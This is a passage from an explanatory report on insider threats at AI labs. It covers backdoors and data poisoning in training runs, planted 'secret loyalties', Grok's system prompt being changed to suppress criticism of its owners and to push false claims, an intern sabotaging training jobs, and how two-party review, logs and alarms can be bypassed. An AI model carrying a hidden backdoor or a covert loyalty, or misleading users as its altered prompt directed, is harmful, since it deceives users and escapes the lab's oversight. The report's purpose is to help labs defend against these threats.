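Somebody will always be able to change the reviewing agent's instructions, replace its model or switch it off, and that person can in effect give its approval. The lab should therefore treat any change to the agent as a change to the list of approvers, and require agreement from two people who have no requests waiting for the agent's decision.

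## Controlling changes to training runs, emergencies and executive overrides

Someone who can change a training run can decide how the finished model behaves, just as someone who can change a reviewing agent's instructions can decide what it approves. A hidden change stays in the model that the lab uses and sells, whereas theft gives somebody else a copy and leaves the lab's own model as it was. The change also won't set off an alarm on copying or outgoing data.

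*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes *sabotage*, changes that make a model worse at its work, from *subversion*, changes that make it serve the attacker. A lab can usually notice sabotage from test scores. One form of subversion is a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the model meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

A research programme run for the US intelligence agencies spent several years looking for ways to find backdoors in AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), confirms that backdoors stay dormant in normal testing. Searching the weights for statistical oddities was much less effective on large models than on small ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful but needed a lot of computation. Even when the teams found a backdoor, they couldn't be sure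 of removing it completely. Models also develop similar weaknesses by accident, so finding one doesn't prove that anybody planted it. A lab therefore can't rely on inspecting the finished model and has to control what goes into the training run.

### Who can change what

The exact jobs differ between labs, but a run usually has six points at which somebody can alter the result.

| Point in the run | Who can usually change it | Main control |
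|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Data engineers, outside suppliers and people who publish on the open web | Two people approve changes to datasets and filters |
| Training code | Most engineers on the project | Independent review; the cluster runs only signed builds |
| Reward settings | The team that shapes the model's answers | Independent review, with examples of answers whose scores change |
| Checkpoints | Anyone who can write to the storage, including service accounts | A signed record that links each checkpoint to its reviewed inputs |
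| System prompt | Product engineers, often within minutes | Review before the change; a quick return to the last approved version |
| Release | Release managers | Two approvers; a check that the released model is the approved one |

Data is the hardest to review because there is so much of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with up to 13 billion weights. If somebody hid 250 such documents among ten million, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them. Automatic filters don't solve the problem either. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to supply 1,000 times as much, but that would still be only about 0.0003% of the training text for a very large model.

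The second person should therefore review the list of sources and the filtering code, and compare how much each source contributed before and after the change. The lab can also plant harmful samples to check that the filters still catch them. Data for the later stages of training, when the lab shapes how the model answers, needs particular care. Most of it comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne think labs may vet it less strictly than text from the web.

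Reviewing the training code achieves little if the cluster runs a different version. With signed builds, a separate system turns the reviewed code into a program and signs it, and the cluster runs only programs with a valid signature. Reward settings, which determine the answers a model learns to prefer, need a different kind of review because a change may be a single number that is easy to read but whose effect is hard to predict. The lab could score the same 10,000 answers under the old and new settings and show the reviewer those whose scores changed most.

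A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run. Somebody could replace one with a version trained elsewhere, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. To detect this, the lab can give each checkpoint *t* a signed record that also covers the record before it:

*r*ₜ = *H*(*w*ₜ, *c*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *g*ₜ, *r*ₜ₋₁)

Here *H* is a hash, *w*ₜ is the weights, and *c*ₜ, *d*ₜ and *g*ₜ identify the reviewed code, data and settings used since the previous checkpoint. If someone later alters any of these, that record and all later ones stop matching. Whoever controls the machine that writes the record could falsify it, so the engineers on the run shouldn't control that machine. An auditor can't easily confirm the record by repeating the run, because large training runs rarely produce exactly the same result twice.

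Saving a model's weights at every training step isn't practical. A trillion-weight model takes two terabytes a copy, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Saving it every thousandth step would take 200 terabytes, but somebody could make a change and reverse it between two checkpoints. The log of code, data and settings therefore has to cover every step.

Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise a model at release and somebody independent to verify that it matches the approved checkpoint. The lab should also record what tests it ran and how it intends the model to behave. After release, it can regularly compare the hash of the model it is serving with that of the approved checkpoint.

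Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of these measures slow people down. A lab can reduce the delay by leaving small experiments unrestricted and applying the full controls only to runs whose models it may release or use to train other models. It should then require a review of any data, code or checkpoints from an experiment before they enter such a run.

### What a two-party review has to guarantee

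SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard for protecting software on its way from its authors to its users. Its *Source* requirements have four levels. From level 2, the system that stores the code must keep a permanent history of who changed it. Level 3 also requires continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to protected code.

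Two different people must approve a change. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the author isn't trusted. They must approve the final version, so an edit after the review needs a new review. Their approval applies in only one context, so an engineer who gets a change to the reward code approved for an experiment needs another approval to use it in the main run.

Reviewers must also see clearly what the change will do. SLSA requires a readable comparison for text but only recommends one for other content, so this guarantee is weakest for model weights. A readable comparison of a huge dataset is also of little use if nobody can read it all.

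SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review if no one person can influence its identity or code. That may suit a program that copies files between repositories. Exempting AI agents would remove most of the protection that review provides, because they write so much of a lab's code and are vulnerable to prompt injection.

SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, lists ways around two-party review. One person may control two accounts, or an administrator may briefly suspend the rule. If changes to documentation don't need review, somebody can disguise a program as documentation. According to the draft, SLSA doesn't address collusion, deceived reviewers or approvals given without reading. A lab can therefore meet level 4 even if its approvers accept everything.

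### The changes to Grok's prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change.

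xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, and Babuschkin wrote that "the system is working as it should". This was a generous reading. Outsiders could see the prompt, which helped, but they caught a mistake that the company's own review should have stopped.

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then began making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in unrelated conversations. X users reported these claims, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement, which admits that the change "circumvented" its review process for prompts. The statement doesn't explain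 whether the employee used somebody else's credential, an administrator's powers or a way around the review that xAI had not blocked.

In February, reviewers apparently missed a bad change to the prompt, and in May someone bypassed review altogether. Better reviewers would have helped only in February. To prevent failures like the one in May, the system that delivers the prompt to users has to reject any version without a valid approval. xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing its prompts.

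In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, including references to Nazis. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update to other code that fed into the chatbot. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which checks it had actually introduced after May. Gruber (2025) noticed that one of the sentences xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts, which the company updated by hand.

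The July failure doesn't prove that anyone avoided review, because reviewers can approve a harmful update by mistake. But it shows that publishing prompts didn't fully fix the problem. The software that deploys a new prompt should publish it automatically, and the review should cover any code that can add text to the prompt.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. In a notice to staff that November, it said he had been unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It accused him of writing and altering code in June and July to attack a research project's training jobs, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026).

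Fortune (2024) reported that posts on Chinese social media put the damage at up to $10 million. ByteDance said that such figures were seriously exaggerated, as was a claim that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company denied any effect on its official projects. ByteDance still sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. People inside the company told 凤凰网 that ByteDance had first left the matter to Tian's university, and sued because he kept denying the attack and blaming another intern.

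The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's reading of the ruling. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

That month Tian gave his own account on a podcast. He admitted using a program to stop another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days (杨, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, 2026). He said the other intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs and that the team's leader hadn't intervened. Five former colleagues replied that the interference had lasted from March to July. They said the faults looked random and the team spent months taking turns to trace them (虎嗅网, *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫*, 2026).

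Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Tian had just raised nearly $30 million for a start-up, and the colleagues say he damaged their work. The award doesn't settle the matter, since it was for breach of contract and only a sixteenth of what ByteDance asked for.

Even on Tian's account, an intern acting alone could interfere with a colleague's training jobs. He apparently used permissions he already held, because he says the company withdrew them soon after it found out.

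If the cluster had checked each machine's software against a signed list before starting a job, the team could have distinguished altered software from a random fault much sooner. The control for deliberately stopped jobs can be simpler. Colleagues sometimes have good reasons to stop each other's jobs, so the system should allow it, but record who did it and why, and notify the job's owner immediately.

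In Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model, a court sentenced an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). He also had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan, less than half of what Tian was ordered to pay, so the amount of compensation is a poor guide to how seriously courts take such cases.

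### Emergency access

A bad prompt can reach millions of users at three in the morning, when few approvers are awake. Many labs will want emergency access for such moments, which lets someone skip normal approval and answer for it afterwards. They will need it less often if one person can already take the safest actions. For example, an on-call engineer could pause a service alone, or restore the last approved prompt, since two people have already reviewed it. The system should exclude old versions with known flaws so that one person can't reintroduce a flaw alone.

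Stopping a training run is riskier, as the ByteDance case shows. The system should save a checkpoint first and notify the team, so that a false alarm causes only a delay.

Emergency access is justified when serious harm is growing, no approver can respond in time, and none of the permitted actions would stop the harm. An idle cluster rarely meets that test. If 10,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, waiting 20 minutes for an approver costs about $6,700, far less than retraining a model because nobody can vouch for a change. Copying the weights should never qualify as an emergency action. A lab that fears losing them in a fire can make a backup in advance, under the normal rule.

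The emergency route becomes routine if it is quicker than the normal one. An engineer uses it in a real crisis and nothing bad happens, so next time she uses it to avoid waking a colleague. Suppose staff make 200 changes a month, and the number going through the emergency route rises from five to 40. One change in five then reaches the run without a second person's approval, although the written rule hasn't changed. The lab should track this share, and if staff keep using the emergency route for the same reason, it should fix the normal route.

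To make the emergency route harder to abuse, the system should immediately tell the other approvers, the security team and the owner of the affected project when someone opens it, and the user shouldn't be able to delay or switch off the notice. A colleague can then object while the work is still going on. Access should cover only the named system and end after, say, 30 minutes. Google's engineers, in the chapter on least privilege described earlier, also suggest allowing emergency access only from specially secured rooms and testing it regularly so that it works when someone needs it.

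Someone outside the team should then review the change within a fixed time, such as two working days, and have the power to undo it. If nobody reviews it by the deadline, the system should automatically reverse the change or pause the run. Otherwise reviews will pile up when people are busy.

For a training run, even two days may be too long, because the model keeps learning from the changed data or code. The system should therefore save a checkpoint before the emergency change and mark every later one as unreviewed. Nobody could release a marked checkpoint until the change passed review. If the change failed, the lab would go back to the saved checkpoint and lose two days of computation.

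A lab that used the emergency route during a run can't honestly claim that two people reviewed every change in that run before it took effect. Under SLSA, an organisation that suspends a control can claim its protection only from a new starting point after restoring it.

### Orders from the top

A chief executive may not need the emergency route. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. They worry that an executive might give a model *secret loyalties*, training it to covertly advance one person's interests in many situations, without a trigger. Such a model could help that person sway policy or public debate while appearing to serve its users. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models available when they wrote weren't capable enough for this,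 but expected that to change soon.

Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron are cited as examples of what can happen when powerful leaders escape accountability. Those companies deceived investors, customers or regulators, which is quite different from secretly retraining a model, and there is no publicly known case of an executive doing that. The argument that one might therefore rests mainly on opportunity and motive. An executive would probably need help from someone who works on the data or the code, though AI agents could reduce that need.

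*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns of a related danger, that a few people could accumulate power without outsiders noticing if a company used its most capable models only internally. It proposes an oversight board and a dedicated team to supervise internal use and enforce the company's rules. Both would need protection from the executives they supervise, since a chief executive who can replace the members can control their decisions.

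Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt a policy on internal use, strong compartmentalisation, and controls or monitoring that apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Its recommendations also cover unauthorised changes to models and internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products.

Auditors have dealt with a similar problem for decades under the name *management override*. Managers can often tell staff to ignore a company's financial controls, even when those controls are sound. The international auditing standard on fraud treats this risk as present in every company, however honest its managers seem. Auditors therefore examine individual accounting entries, look for bias in managers' estimates, and ask for the business reason behind unusual transactions.

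An independent reviewer could do much the same at a lab. She would look for changes that never went through the approval system, exceptions that a senior person requested, and training runs with no clear purpose. She should report to the board, because the executives whose orders she is checking could suppress her findings. The lab can also separate the power to order a change from the power to make it. If executives' accounts have no administrator rights and can't write to training code, an executive who wants a change has to ask someone else to make it, and that person may refuse.

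The main objection is that waiting a week for a committee to meet would be dangerous when someone must decide quickly, for example because a model is causing harm or an intruder is in the network. Anthropic's policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors are already creating.

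The objection is strong for decisions to stop something. A chief executive should be able to pause a run or withdraw a model without asking anyone. The objection is much weaker for changes to a model, because a quick change doesn't have to be secret. If a security fix can't wait, the chief executive can order an engineer to use the emergency route, with the same notices and later review as for anyone else.

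### Who could refuse

A two-person rule restrains a chief executive only if the second person can refuse him even though he controls her pay and promotion. If every approver reports to him, the log may record two approvals for a decision he made alone.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report anonymously that the company isn't following it. They can choose between several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect those who report from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such provision for reports about the chief executive, although the executives who receive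 them may well work for him.

Anonymity also gives little protection to an approver who has just refused an order, because the chief executive knows who she is. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents. An engineer who reviews training code may therefore not be covered.

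An approver's protection has to be in place before an executive orders her to approve a request. The board could appoint a few approvers for fixed terms and require its own consent to dismiss them, move them or cut their pay. The approval system could send every refusal of an executive's request directly to a board member, so that the approver wouldn't have to decide whether to report her boss. The executive shouldn't be able to take the same request to a more compliant approver, and any appeal should go to the board. If the chief executive also controls the board, the appeal has to go to someone outside his control, such as an independent trust or a regulator.

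## Reading the logs, investigating and testing the controls

If an approver refuses an executive's request, the board can learn of it from the log only if the log is intact and someone outside the executive's control reads it. The same applies to a borrowed key or a careless approval. Each entry names an account, so an investigator still has to work out who was using it.

### From a log entry to a person

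Suppose the log shows that Ben's account approved a copy of the weights at 2:14 a.m. on a Sunday. Somebody used Ben's credential, and an investigator has to compare the entry with other records to find out whether it was Ben.

She can start by checking which device sent the approval, which the log can show if the lab gives each laptop its own certificate, stored in a chip. The network address gives a rough location, but it can be wrong if the sender used a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another place. Badge records show whether Ben's badge opened a door that night, though he could have followed a colleague in without scanning. The time of the approval is weak evidence at a lab where many people work late, unless Ben was on a plane then.

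For each record, the investigator should ask who could have produced it without Ben. Somebody who took his rucksack might have his laptop, badge and key, so all three records would wrongly point to Ben. A camera at the entrance doesn't depend on anything in the rucksack. Agreement between records is strong evidence only when they have different weaknesses. Ding's laptop and badge gave conflicting locations because they were in different countries.

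A simple calculation shows how the evidence adds up. Let *L* be how many times likelier a sign is if somebody else used the account than if the owner did. For two unrelated signs:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × *L*₁ × *L*₂

Suppose someone other than the owner gives one approval in 1,000. An unfamiliar laptop is 20 times more likely with those approvals than with the owner's, and a missing badge record is ten times more likely. Together, the two signs raise the odds from 1:999 to 200:999, or a chance of about one in six. That justifies calling Ben but not accusing him. If Ben often works from home at weekends on an old laptop, both signs have the same innocent cause, and the real chance is lower.

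The signs of a shared credential nearly all have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One account active on two devices at once | A program left running on the second | Whether somebody was typing on both |
| Request and approval from the same laptop | A shared machine in a secure room | Camera footage or the room's entry record |
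| An account in use while its owner is on leave | The owner answered an urgent call | A call to the owner |
| A sudden change in the files an account opens | A new project | The manager's record of who works on what |

When the investigator calls Ben, she should ask "What did you approve on Sunday?" rather than "Did you approve this copy?" If he lent his key, he may not know the answer to the first question, but he can easily say yes to the second.

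### Who keeps the logs

An administrator who can edit the log can remove evidence of her own actions, so the people who keep the logs should not be the people whose actions they record. NIST's catalogue of security controls warns that privileged users who are subject to an audit may interfere with its records. It suggests storing the records on a separate system and letting only some privileged users manage logging. Another control requires dual authorisation to move or delete audit records that the organisation selects.

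The uneditable storage that RAND proposes is safer, but a lab may still need dual authorisation for rare deletions, such as when a program mistakenly logs a password. One of the two approvers should come from outside the engineering department, and the lab should record what it deleted and why.

Someone can also hide an action by switching off logging first. Numbering the entries makes a gap visible, and the system can raise an alarm when a busy server stops sending entries. If every server sends its entries to the separate store within seconds, an intruder who later takes over a server can add false entries but can't change the ones already sent.

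The log keepers need checking too. They should have no power to request or approve access to weights, and a second system should record their searches. Whoever runs the second system also needs checking, and so on. The lab can avoid an endless series of checkers by sending an outside auditor a hash of the whole log each day. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but if anyone later rewrites an old entry, the log will no longer match the auditor's hash.

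The lab also has to decide how long to keep its logs. Google could trace Ding's uploads because it still had network records from 2022 when it searched them at the end of 2023. If it had deleted each record after a year, it would have lost the records of the first seven months of his copying.

### Why most alarms are false

Even with accurate logs, software that searches them for misuse will mostly raise false alarms, because misuse is rare. Suppose a lab records 10,000 access events a day and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That makes ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one misuse happens each year and the software has an 80% chance of catching it, the lab gets 0.8 true alerts a year on average, so about one alert in 4,600 is real.

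In general, let *N* be the number of honest events in a year, *f* the share that the software wrongly flags, *m* the number of misuses and *d* the chance of catching each one. The share of alerts that are real is:

*md* / (*md* + *Nf*)

Catching more of the misuse hardly helps. Even if the software caught every case, only one alert in about 3,650 would be real.

One analyst could handle ten alarms a day in half their working time, or about 900 hours a year at 15 minutes each. But they would close thousands of false alarms for every real one, and would probably come to expect the next one to be false too. The Claude Code users described earlier became much less careful after only 50 prompts.

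A lab can improve the odds in several ways, which the table compares using invented figures.

| Change | False alarms a year | True alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,650 | 0.8 | 1 in 4,600 |
| Stricter threshold: flags 0.01% of honest events and catches 50% of misuse | 365 | 0.5 | 1 in 730 |
| Watch only the 100 daily events that involve weights | 36.5 | 0.8 | 1 in 47 |
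| Require a second, unrelated sign, present in 1% of false alarms and 80% of real ones | 36.5 | 0.64 | 1 in 58 |
| Watch only weights and require the second sign | 0.4 | 0.64 | About 2 in 3 |

A stricter alert threshold is the easiest change, but it causes the lab to miss more misuse. Watching fewer events works better, provided that they include the misuse, but it would miss someone copying design documents, as Ding did. Where nobody has standing access, alarms for access outside an approved period should also produce few false alerts.

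Many false alarms have the same cause. If a nightly backup produces four of the ten daily alarms, changing the rule for the backup program removes 1,460 alarms a year. But someone could use any such exclusion to avoid detection, so a second person should approve each one and the lab should review them regularly.

The alarms are also more useful than they appear from the table, because credential lending is probably far more common than theft. If staff lent credentials 50 times a year and the software caught 80% of those loans, about one alert in 90 would reveal a loan. Most of these loans would call for faster access or a conversation, not a criminal investigation.

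AI can reduce the effort needed for the first check of each alarm. But an AI that reads only the entry that triggered the alarm adds no independent evidence, so it should also consult records such as badge data and leave calendars.

### The Alfozan investigation

In October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the evidence at trial.

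*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (Department of Justice, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco around 30 September. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it two days earlier. *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a security team found the recorder in a routine sweep, so the discovery did not come from an alarm on a computer system.

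The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. According to the fullest account of the FBI's affidavit, Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026), cameras elsewhere in the offices recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including for about four hours on the 28th. He was not authorized to enter the room. Only executives and their assistants could reserve it, but that rule could not physically keep anyone out.

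According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify the device and its origin, and that this led it to a specific employee. The company then went to the FBI. By 5 October the room had a hidden camera, which filmed a man checking behind the television. The affidavit identifies him as Alfozan. On the same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room. They found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board, which they removed. He later sent the company a list of missing items, and the list Gioino quotes doesn't include the board.

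Prosecutors also rely on two sets of messages to AI systems. They say Alfozan asked an internal OpenAI tool, about six weeks before the recorder appeared, which meeting rooms held at least six people and where outside partners usually met. Between 24 and 30 September, somebody used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building a recorder. Prosecutors attribute those messages to him, and the complaint doesn't charge her.

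Investigators therefore had to connect an account to someone other than its named owner. The wife's account contained references to Alfozan's personal chatbot account and shared identifiers and network addresses with it. A shared network address is weak evidence of who used an account when two people live together. The other links are stronger, but prosecutors still have to persuade a jury that he was the one typing.

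In August, the questions to the internal tool would have looked ordinary, because employees often ask about meeting rooms. An alarm for such questions would only have added false alerts. Once staff had found the recorder, though, an investigator could search the logs for anyone who had asked about rooms like that one. Logs are much more useful for searching from a known event than for picking out one bad event among millions.

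Most of the other evidence came from the sweep, the cameras, the bag and an account in another person's name, rather than from the access logs. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

### What each side says

The October affidavit left open whether the recorder had captured any conversation, because nobody could recover or decrypt the files on its memory card. Prosecutors made broader claims in November. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports their allegation that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. Focal News, a small local outlet, reports in *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, along with AI-generated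 transcripts. Prosecutors say many of the discussions may contain trade secrets.

Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" in October and asked the public not to draw conclusions from his client's Saudi nationality. Prosecutors say Alfozan was days away from leaving for Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. The defence replied that he was going there for his paternity leave and had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

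In November the defence asked the court to release Alfozan, saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had wrongly presumed the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

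Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan in October but agreed to a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The complaint doesn't allege spying. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. A day after the ruling, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

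KQED and Focal News overstate the camera evidence when they describe the footage of 5 October as showing Alfozan planting the recorder. The complaint dates the installation to about 28 September, when the room had no camera, so the footage can show only that he looked behind the television a week later. An investigator's report should separate what a record shows from what the investigator infers from it.

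A lab that suspects theft should first copy the relevant logs to a place the suspect can't reach, then compare the records, and only then question anyone. In the Ding case, Google's investigator questioned him early, accepted a signed statement and closed the case. OpenAI and the FBI gathered more evidence before the arrest. If weights may be leaving at that moment, the lab should cut off access at once, even though this will alert the suspect. Ordinary credential lending rarely needs such secrecy, and a quick question to the credential's owner is usually enough.

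### Checking that people follow the rule

Investigations start after something has gone wrong, so a lab also needs to test its controls when nothing seems wrong. A government audit of the NSA suggests that practice can fall far short of policy.

Snowden had borrowed a colleague's certificate, and after his disclosures the NSA promised two-person controls for its administrators. The Defense Department's inspector general completed a classified audit of these and related reforms in August 2016, and a redacted version became public the following year. The NSA had introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, but it had not consistently locked the server racks inside. It also had not fully introduced software to monitor privileged users or meaningfully reduced the number of people with privileged access.

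The audit didn't show that anybody had exploited these gaps, and the agency had made some progress across a huge number of sites. But the gaps remained three years after Snowden's leaks, at an agency with every reason to take the problem seriously. A lab that introduced its own rule recently should expect similar gaps. Its auditors should try the doors and racks themselves, and compare the access list against the accounts that work.

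Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who had disagreed about the value of extra guards, later wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a collection of mistakes from past cases. These include assuming that staff follow security rules and that somebody will read the warning signs correctly. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, several people had noticed signs of his extremism, but his performance reviews remained favourable. Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on background checks or any single safeguard, because insiders may know the security measures well enough to get around them.

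Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which security had failed, so their guide can't show how often the same habits do no harm. It is most useful as a list of assumptions to test. For instance, a lab could take an old case in which several departments each noticed something odd, remove the names, and see whether its current staff would connect the observations.

### Exercises with staff who have agreed to them

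The lab can test the whole system by asking volunteers to try to get around its controls. Fake requests test approvers, and staged calls test a help desk, but neither shows whether anybody would notice two colleagues sharing a key. The volunteers will be doing something the rules normally forbid, so they need written permission, and nobody should feel obliged to take part.

The lab creates a dummy model, a file of random numbers as large as the real weights, and protects it with the same controls. Volunteers then try to copy it. They may lend each other their credentials but may not use those of anyone outside the exercise. The volunteers' credentials must not work on the real weights during the exercise. A referee monitors the exercise and can stop it at any time. Approvers and analysts agree beforehand that exercises will take place, but they don't know when.

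Afterwards the referee notes whether they succeeded, how long it took somebody to notice, and which record led to their detection. The exercise can also test attribution, because the referee knows who used each account. The investigators can try to work this out from the logs and then check their answers with the referee.

The results show how realistic a figure like the 80% in the base-rate example is. If staff detect 14 of 20 attempts, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. Volunteers may also be easier to catch than a real thief, who has more time to prepare and more reason to be careful. A low detection rate is therefore a clear warning, but a high one is only weak evidence that staff would catch a real thief.

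As with the approvers' tests, the lab should use a missed attempt to improve the alarms, not to discipline the analysts.

### What a board should ask for

A board can't read logs, but it can ask for a few figures every quarter.

| Figure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The fewest people who can copy the weights after any one loan of a credential | Whether the two-person rule survives a loan |
| How many people can change the logs or the alarm rules | Whether someone could hide an action alone |
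| The share of exercises that staff detected, and how long they took | The chance of noticing real misuse |
| The share of alarms that an analyst examined within a day | Whether anyone reads the alarms |
| The share of requests refused, with planted requests shown separately | Whether approvers judge what they see |
| The number of exceptions in force, and the age of the oldest | How much access bypasses the rule |

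The lab needs to know its detection rate to interpret the number of credential loans it finds. If it found seven last quarter, staff may rarely share credentials, or the lab may rarely notice when they do. If exercises suggest that it detects 70% of loans, the true number is probably closer to ten.

Targets can distort these figures. A security chief whose bonus depends on closing alarms quickly can tell analysts to spend less time on each one, or raise the threshold so that fewer go off. The board should have someone outside her department calculate at least some of the figures, and should ask about sudden improvements as well as sudden declines.

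### What regulators could see in confidence

Publishing all of this would help people who want to get around the controls, but if the company kept it private, outsiders would have to take its word. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests a middle course. The guide covers models that companies use internally, often for weeks or months before release, and sets out a single report format meant to satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice.

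The guide sorts the evidence on insider threats into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers what an insider could do with the model, including how much more it would help with something dangerous than public models do. It also covers how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past its safeguards. For motive, the company would describe its vetting and report its records of security violations and statistics from its insider-risk programme. For opportunity, the category closest to multi-party control, it would report how many people have each level of access, how it monitors and logs what they do, what prevents misuse, and how it defends against social engineering.

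Delaney and colleagues want companies to send this material to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing it could give malicious insiders "a roadmap". They think reporting on misbehaviour by the AI models themselves is more suitable for a public summary. They acknowledge that their recommendations go further than the law and current practice, particularly on insiders. California and New York laws require reports on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but leave companies much discretion over the contents.

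The number of people at each level of access is probably the most valuable item, since it is hard to misrepresent and regulators could compare it between labs. "Statistics" from an insider-risk programme could be almost anything, such as the number of employees who watched a training video. A regulator would learn more from the results of exercises and the list of exceptions.

Confidentiality has drawbacks too. Employees who would recognize a wrong figure can't correct it if they never see it, and a regulator that collects every lab's weaknesses becomes an attractive target. A company could reduce the first problem by publishing when it filed the annex and whether anyone independent had checked the figures. The regulator would need its own two-person rule for opening the annexes.

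### What monitoring costs

The records that connect an account with a person also show when she arrives, how often she works at night and whom she works with. A lab can justify collecting these records when an employee accesses model weights, but the case is weaker for an employee who never does, and weaker still for collecting private messages.

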